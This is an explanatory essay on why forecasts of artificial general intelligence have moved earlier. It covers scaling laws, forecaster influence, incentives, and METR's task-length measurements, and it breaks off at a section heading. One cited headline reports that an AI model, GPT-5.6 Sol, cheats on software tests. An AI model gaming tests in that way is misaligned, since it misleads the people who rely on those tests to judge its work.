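# Why forecasts of artificial general intelligence have moved closer: scaling trends, influential optimists and incentives

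## What a timeline forecast says and how the dates have moved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Around 2020, most published guesses put it decades away. As of late 2026, many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies expect it within a few years. Surveys of the wider field still give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

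A timeline forecast gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for the arrival of AGI or a similar milestone. Governments and investors now plan around such forecasts, so it matters why predictions of early arrival have spread. The three main explanations can all be partly true: progress in AI may have warranted earlier dates, prominent optimists may have influenced other people's forecasts, and companies and individuals may have benefited from predicting early dates.

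### How to read a forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster estimates the chance that AGI will arrive in each coming year. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the year | 5% | 8% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 47% |
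| Chance of arrival by the year's end | 5% | 13% | 24% | 33% | 40% | 46% | 50% | 53% | |

The forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033, the median. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029. The median is four years later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before the forecast is made, but it could take decades or never arrive, and those possibilities push the median later without moving the peak. Someone with these beliefs can honestly tell a reporter that AGI could arrive by 2028, that 2029 is the most likely year, or that the odds don't reach even until 2033. This is usually called a short timeline because the median falls within about ten years of the date of the forecast. A long timeline has a later median.

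The passing of time also moves the dates. If 2027 ends without AGI and our forecaster has learned nothing else, she has to spread that year's 5% over the remaining years. Her new median is the point where her old running total reached 52.5%, in 2034. So a median should move later in a year without news, and a forecaster who keeps the same date year after year has in effect become more confident.

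Some news coverage of the famous forecast *AI 2027* has confused its mode with its median. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Around the turn of 2026 the group released a new model with later dates. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, then compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look bigger than it was. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how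 our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* and admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and the ones in use differ enough to change a forecast date by years. The strictest popular definition comes from Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter forecasts. AI Impacts explains that Metaculus scores users on accuracy and combines their forecasts into a "community prediction" that gives some users more weight than others. It is not a betting market. Its AGI question opened in August 2020, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the conditions. Among other things, a single system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and be able to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari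 given suitable robotic parts and instructions.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, uses a less demanding definition in its tracker of expert forecasts, where AGI means that machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives that a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Public forecasts rarely include more than this kind of definition and probabilities for three dates.

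A system might be able to run a law firm and a physics department but not assemble the model Ferrari that the Metaculus question requires. Alexander and FutureSearch would call it AGI, but the Metaculus question would stay open. Another system could pass the Metaculus tests and still be unable to hold an office job for a month. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore cannot be checked unless it defines AGI, because in 2030 the forecaster could claim success under one definition or ask for more time under another.

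Even within the same community, forecast dates vary widely with the definition of general AI. In mid-2026 Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first general one in November 2030, more than three years later. Users of Manifold, another forecasting site, use a much vaguer test, the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, suggests that the different criteria may explain why their dates differ.

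There is also a gap between what AI could do and what it does. Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. His dates for AGI and for the transformation of office work could easily be a decade apart, and a headline could report either one.

Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement over timelines, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

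### The swings from 2020 to 2026

The largest move came early. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts shifted over about five years from mid-century towards the 2030s, and that those tied to specific capabilities, such as forecasts on Metaculus, went from about fifty years away to about five. The Decoder, an AI news site, calculated that the forecast on the weaker Metaculus question had moved about 25 years closer since early 2020. Much of the shortening among individual forecasters came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 four months later.

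In late 2024 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI closely, the belief that AGI was near then spread quickly through the AI world. Company leaders spoke of AGI arriving within two to five years, and *AI 2027* was very widely read.

Forecasts then moved later. In the second half of 2025 it became clear that the new models' skill in mathematics and code was not carrying over to messier work, and that part of their gains came from extra computing that would be expensive to scale up again. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. In between, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) first moved earlier, to April 2030 by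 February 2025, and then later, to July 2032 by August.

| Metaculus reading | Median for AGI | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

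Some of the shift to later dates would have happened even without bad news about AI progress. The February 2025 curve had a quarter of its probability before mid-October 2026, so the median was bound to move slightly later with each month that passed without AGI.

Forecasts changed direction again in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day, both much better at coding and at long tasks without supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had already gone viral over the winter. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They attributed the change mainly to faster growth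 in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was back at November 2030.

In February 2025 the median forecast date was about five years away, and in mid-2026 it was a little over four years away. Over those sixteen months or so, as the mood went from excitement to gloom and back, the date moved seven months later. The case that something brought forecasts closer therefore has to rest mostly on the years before 2025, or on what happened in the autumn of 2026.

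A community median can move because different people take part, even if no one changes their mind. The AGI question had about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 by mid-2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* avoids this problem by charting the same fifteen forecasters over time. Most are individuals, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but one entry is the Metaculus community. Most of the fifteen moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026, when the chart's data end, moved earlier. At least in this group, the dates shifted because forecasters changed their minds.

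The group may not be representative of other forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a companion post, includes only people who had published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some statement of uncertainty, which leaves out most well-known people in AI. The post also treats "superhuman coder" and "99% of remote work" as close enough to the same target, rounds all forecasts to four dates, and relies on guesses for some of the ranges. The chart is therefore decent evidence of which way forecasts have moved, but not of the exact years.

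The sharpest revision of 2026 came after both of these readings. In August the AI Futures Project shifted its dates only slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is narrower than AGI. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to AGI, they gave chances of 35% to 65% before 2028.

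In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thought that some people were overreacting, and that many of them were only catching up with facts they should have taken in months before.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If evidence drives the dates, forecasters should move them earlier when systems do better than expected and later when they do worse, regardless of who employs the forecasters. Their forecasts should also prove accurate as the predicted milestones fall due. The record since 2024 fits the first expectation fairly well, since new models or new measurements accompanied each change in direction. On accuracy, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters (people with a proven record in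 forecasting tournaments) and AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

If evidence drives the revisions, their direction should also be unpredictable. A forecaster who has used all her information cannot know which way she will revise next, because her probability today should already equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold tomorrow. Long runs of revisions in one direction are a sign that people react too slowly, and regular reversals are a sign that they overreact. FutureSearch's author admits having a feeling about which way the next update will go. 80,000 Hours suspects overshooting in both directions and thinks some excitement in early 2026 was "hype feeding on itself".

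The second explanation is that influential optimists move the dates. If so, forecasts should jump after a widely read essay or interview, even without a new result, and the people who read it should change their forecasts more than those who did not. In the extreme case, an information cascade, each person defers to earlier opinions and adds no information of their own. Influence would also make agreement between forecasts weaker evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat the common movement of surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. But a Metaculus user can read the survey and study the model before entering a number, so the methods are less independent than they look.

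If incentives drive the dates, executives who need to raise money should give earlier dates than people with nothing to sell, and should be slow to push them back after disappointments. They should also use their own money and make plans as if they were less confident in those dates than they say. In 2025 Amodei moved his date later, but this is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation because the chart's definitions are so loose.

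The timing of a revision often doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest single reason for its November change. That report was new evidence, but it was also the judgement of a few widely trusted people, and it concerned the internal pace of a company with a strong interest in how fast it appears to be moving.

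## The argument from scaling laws

The simplest case for a short timeline is an extrapolation from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it). If the extrapolation is sound, much of the move to earlier dates needs no other explanation. It runs in four steps:

1. A language model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows.
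2. Training compute grows exponentially, and so does the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
3. As the error falls, models become able to do a broader range of tasks.
4. General ability therefore arrives once the error is low enough, on a date that anyone can read off the trend.

Researchers have measured the fall in error and the growth in compute. The link between error and ability is much less exact, and nobody knows what level of error corresponds to AGI, so anyone forecasting a date has to assume one.

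### How error falls with compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 means about 37%.

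At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that loss followed simple power laws. For a developer who splits compute sensibly between model size and data, their fit was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. Similar curves related loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095. Some of the trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude without bending. Amodei guided the project, and Jared Kaplan is now chief science officer at Amodei's company, Anthropic. Some of the people who discovered the trend have since built a company on it.

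Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that their scaling law would have to fail at very roughly 10²⁴ operations of training compute. Their training method added so little data as compute grew that, beyond this point, the law would predict a lower loss than the data made possible. Training GPT-4 took far more operations than that.

By then the recipe had changed. Given ten times the compute, the OpenAI team had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla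 with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Their formula was

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

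Those constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed much of the data from a chart and found that the published curve fitted it badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla paper had rounded its results too coarsely. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It supports Chinchilla's well-known advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

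Companies now depart from that advice on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run once it has users.

The general scaling pattern has held up better than any specific formula for it. The 2022 correction suggested earlier dates for AGI, because it meant that the same compute could produce a better model than forecasters had assumed.

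### What exponential growth buys

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. If training compute grows fourfold a year, roughly its pace over the past decade, the halving takes ten years. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, "effective" compute grows 24-fold a year, and the halving takes a little over four years.

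The 2022 formula gives a very different result because it includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the remaining 0.16 takes about 49 times the compute.

| What halves | Extra compute | Years at 4× a year | Years at 24× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, 2020 curve | about 1,000,000× | 10 | 4.4 |
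| Loss above the floor, corrected 2022 curve | about 49× | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A forecaster could support a slow story or a fast one by choosing a row, and neither row contains a date for AGI.

Exponential growth in compute also doesn't guarantee exponential growth in results. On the 2020 curve, fourfold growth in compute lowers the loss by about 7% a year. From a starting loss of 2, the loss falls by 0.13 in the first year and by only 0.07 in the tenth, even though the tenth year uses about 260,000 times as much compute.

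Measures of ability show a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score, which rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On this scale, exponential growth in inputs has produced linear progress. But when Ho and colleagues converted the score into the length of task a model can complete, progress was exponential, with a doubling time of about five months. Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on the unit of measurement.

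### How four writers turned the trend into an expectation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known short statement of the idea, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper, while methods that build in human knowledge do better for a while and then fall behind. His examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay does not predict when AGI will arrive, and reading it as a case for AGI requires assuming that a pattern from separate, well-defined fields also holds for general ability.

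A year later GPT-3 made that assumption look more reasonable. It was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and many people had expected diminishing returns. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that returns had not diminished, and that GPT-3 had gained abilities it had not been trained for, such as learning a task from a few examples. He concluded that larger networks would keep gaining new abilities as a by-product of better prediction. This is the third step of the argument, and it is hard to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which error falls as a power law, from a strong one, in which new abilities emerge as error falls. An experiment could refute the weak version, but they argue that no result could count against the strong one because it does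 not specify which abilities will appear or when.

Forecasting a date requires an estimate of how much compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, attempted one in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her estimates were based on biological reference points, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, about 10⁴¹. Several others, which assumed a network of roughly brain-like size, fell in between. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending to find when the available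 compute would meet the requirement. Her median was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

Cotra was open about how uncertain the requirement was. Covering its range of seventeen orders of magnitude takes more than twelve years even at 24-fold annual growth, and 28 years at fourfold growth.

In his widely read *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner counted gains of half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published by Notes from the Circus, recounts that he likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and said that AGI by 2027 required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". The growth in compute is measured, but the school grades are an analogy, and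 Aschenbrenner had to assume that one more jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce something that could do an AI researcher's job.

Cotra and Aschenbrenner extrapolated the same kinds of trend, but their dates for AGI were more than twenty years apart. The four years of fast progress between their forecasts explain some of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the different thresholds they chose for AGI. No measurement determines that threshold, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement or someone else's, which means influence and incentives can affect even a quantitative forecast.

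### Whether lower error means more ability

Kaplan and colleagues did not settle whether lower loss would improve performance on tasks people care about. Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-3.5 was a fluent chatbot, while GPT-4, with a loss only 8% lower, could usefully reason step by step. The newest models are below 0.8. These figures cannot be compared with the losses above because the test set is different. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76.

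This supports the claim that small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability, but it also shows how little the curve helps to predict those gains. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI's chief scientist cannot tell which abilities the next reduction will bring, an outsider cannot use the same curve to predict when AGI will arrive.

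Loss can also mislead pessimists. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The gains came from post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, and above all from teaching it to reason. Mint's *Explained* notes that OpenAI lists this as a weakness of its measure, because step-by-step reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering the loss. Anyone who watched only the loss curve would have missed most of the progress of those years and might have settled on a long timeline for a bad reason. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

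Anthropic published its own curve the following month. Loss falls on that curve too, but Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

A more basic objection is that ability is not a single quantity, so it cannot be extrapolated as one. Notes from the Circus makes this argument against Aschenbrenner and against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. It argues that school grades describe a series of developmental changes in children and cannot be used as a scale of ability.

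Ho and colleagues built a single score for each model, which accounted for about 70% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. This is partial evidence that ability has a common core, because without one a single number should predict results poorly. The predictions were not exact, and Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that involves images. Overall, one scale works fairly well for what benchmarks measure. But benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism, so a model could keep scoring higher while remaining poor at large parts of ordinary jobs.

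### Whether the data will run out

The 2022 formula made data a potential bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 26 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, so the larger model would need nearly all of it.

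That model would also take nearly 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, according to Kaplan. At fourfold growth a year, a company starting from 10²⁶ would reach the limit in a little under four years, around 2030. Companies could reach it sooner because they now train small models on more data than the formula recommends.

Developers can put off the limit by reusing text, buying private data or having models write new training material. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, since a model can learn from its own attempts at problems. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. It is harder to do for management or legal strategy, where results may take months to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress towards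 AGI much more than progress in mathematics.

### The price of reasoning

The reasoning models of late 2024 gave companies two more things to scale. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The other was inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. Letting a model reason for longer improves its answers, up to a point.

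Ord argued in a series of essays in 2025 that scaling reinforcement learning and scaling inference are both expensive ways to improve a model. A model trained on text learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord calculated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that a gain requiring 100 times as much inference would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early gains from reinforcement learning looked cheap because companies had been spending so little on it. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, each further tenfold increase costs as much as several frontier models. Extra inference costs the company money every time someone uses the model.

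Epoch AI has responded that the high cost of inference is largely temporary. A new ability is expensive at first, but better models and hardware quickly make the same level of performance cheaper. In a 2025 analysis, the group found that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

The two positions are compatible, because Ord is concerned with the cost of the next advance, while Epoch AI is describing what happens to the price of the last one. Which matters more depends on the definition of AGI. If a system counts as AGI as soon as it can do the work at any price, falling prices do little to bring the date forward. If it must also be cheaper than people, as in FutureSearch's definition, a first version that costs more than a human worker does not count, and the date depends heavily on how fast prices fall.

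Ord's argument also gives a reason to expect progress to slow if reinforcement learning is all that companies have left to scale. In 2026, companies still had other things to scale. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's record as showing that loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, followed by a very large improvement up to GPT-6.2.

### How much of the progress came from algorithms

Extrapolations from compute can mislead if compute was not the main cause of progress. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size. Any difference in ability within a family should come from compute alone. They used these differences to estimate the effect of compute, then attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of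 ability fell about sixfold a year. Without any growth in compute, this would have raised the ability score by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the total trend.

The estimate rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Estimates from individual families ranged from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The sixfold figure in the worked example is therefore a rough central guess. If the true gain were twofold, halving the loss on the 2020 curve would take nearly seven years instead of four.

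Evidence from inside the companies suggests that algorithms account for a larger share of progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Anyone who relies on those overestimates will credit extra compute with gains that came from better methods. METR, whose November report moved several forecasts, also had access to Anthropic's internal data and, according to AP, confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms.

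Progress can continue for a time even if training runs stop growing, which weakens one of the main arguments for long timelines. But ideas are harder to predict than compute. Data centres take years to build and leave a record of orders and permits, while a new training method may appear without warning or not at all. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

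Progress in algorithms is also hard to separate from growth in compute. Researchers need large amounts of compute to test new ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some ideas help only at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduces the compute that large models need by a factor of 10 to 50, while some other improvements help small models little or even harm them. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute drives both compute growth and algorithmic progress, so when compute grows more slowly, so does the length of task that AI can complete. Their model excludes by assumption the scenario that many people with very short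 timelines have in mind, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more hardware.

### When growth in compute slows

Fourfold annual growth cannot last long. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has argued that money, chips and electricity can sustain roughly the current pace until about 2028, and that at least one of them will probably become a serious constraint by about 2032. In his view, AGI will either arrive around 2030 or probably take much longer. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about the 2020s, when companies can still raise spending from a low base.

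The AI companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Going from just under half to all of it would only slightly more than double their compute, which takes about six months at fourfold annual growth. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, and annual investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion.

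Companies have already gone through one compute shortage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5, in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, breaking the pattern of earlier versions. Continuing the trend would have meant a training run of about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. At the time, reasoning improved models with less compute. Many commentators declared scaling dead, but Transformer called it a pause, and the pretraining gains of 2026 proved Transformer right. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes those gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automating its own work.

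People with short timelines are encouraged by this history. When larger models seemed to be reaching their limits, researchers found that they had been using too little data. When pretraining stalled, they scaled reasoning, and then pretraining picked up again. Perhaps they will find something else to scale in 2030. But these few cases all fall within about six years, and total compute grew rapidly throughout. Nobody has yet seen whether researchers will keep finding new ideas when the hardware budget stops growing.

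A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should put an unusually high chance of AGI on the years before the slowdown and a lower chance on each year after it. This is one reason so many forecasts peak around the end of the decade and have a long tail after that. If compute growth slows and AGI has not arrived, the forecaster should move her median much later.

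## Measured trends and the forecasting models built on them

Forecasters cannot tell from a loss curve which jobs an AI system can do. METR tries to measure that more directly with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so anyone can extend the trend to a month or a year of work and read off a date. Kokotajlo's group built its forecasts on METR's chart, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development.

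### How METR measures a time horizon

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every answer.

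METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks METR had no usable human times, so its researchers estimated them. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

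Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might therefore have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and, on the same curve, a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

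METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon marks a 50% success rate across tasks of that length, but the odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

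Success half the time is also a low bar for most jobs. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon only about a seventieth. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

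### Faster doubling since 2024

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements in January, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run trend did not change, but the recent trend became steeper.

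| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But the original tasks also showed faster growth since 2024, so the new tasks were not the only cause.

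Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was the last model on this version of the chart. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 5 hours 20 minutes. The best models' horizon had roughly tripled in under five months, at least as fast as the post-2024 trend.

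The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's running version of the single ability score that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, offers a partial check on METR's trend. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index can combine far more tests than METR's chart because it does not tie ability to human working time, but its units are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up after April 2024, around the same time that METR's trend steepened. The two measures are not fully independent, because they include many of the same models and both favour tasks that a computer can score. Still, a quirk in METR's choice of tasks could hardly have produced the same acceleration in Epoch AI's index.

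METR's November estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled also relies on the index. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025, and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's account, parts of which Anthropic redacted.

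### From a trend to a date

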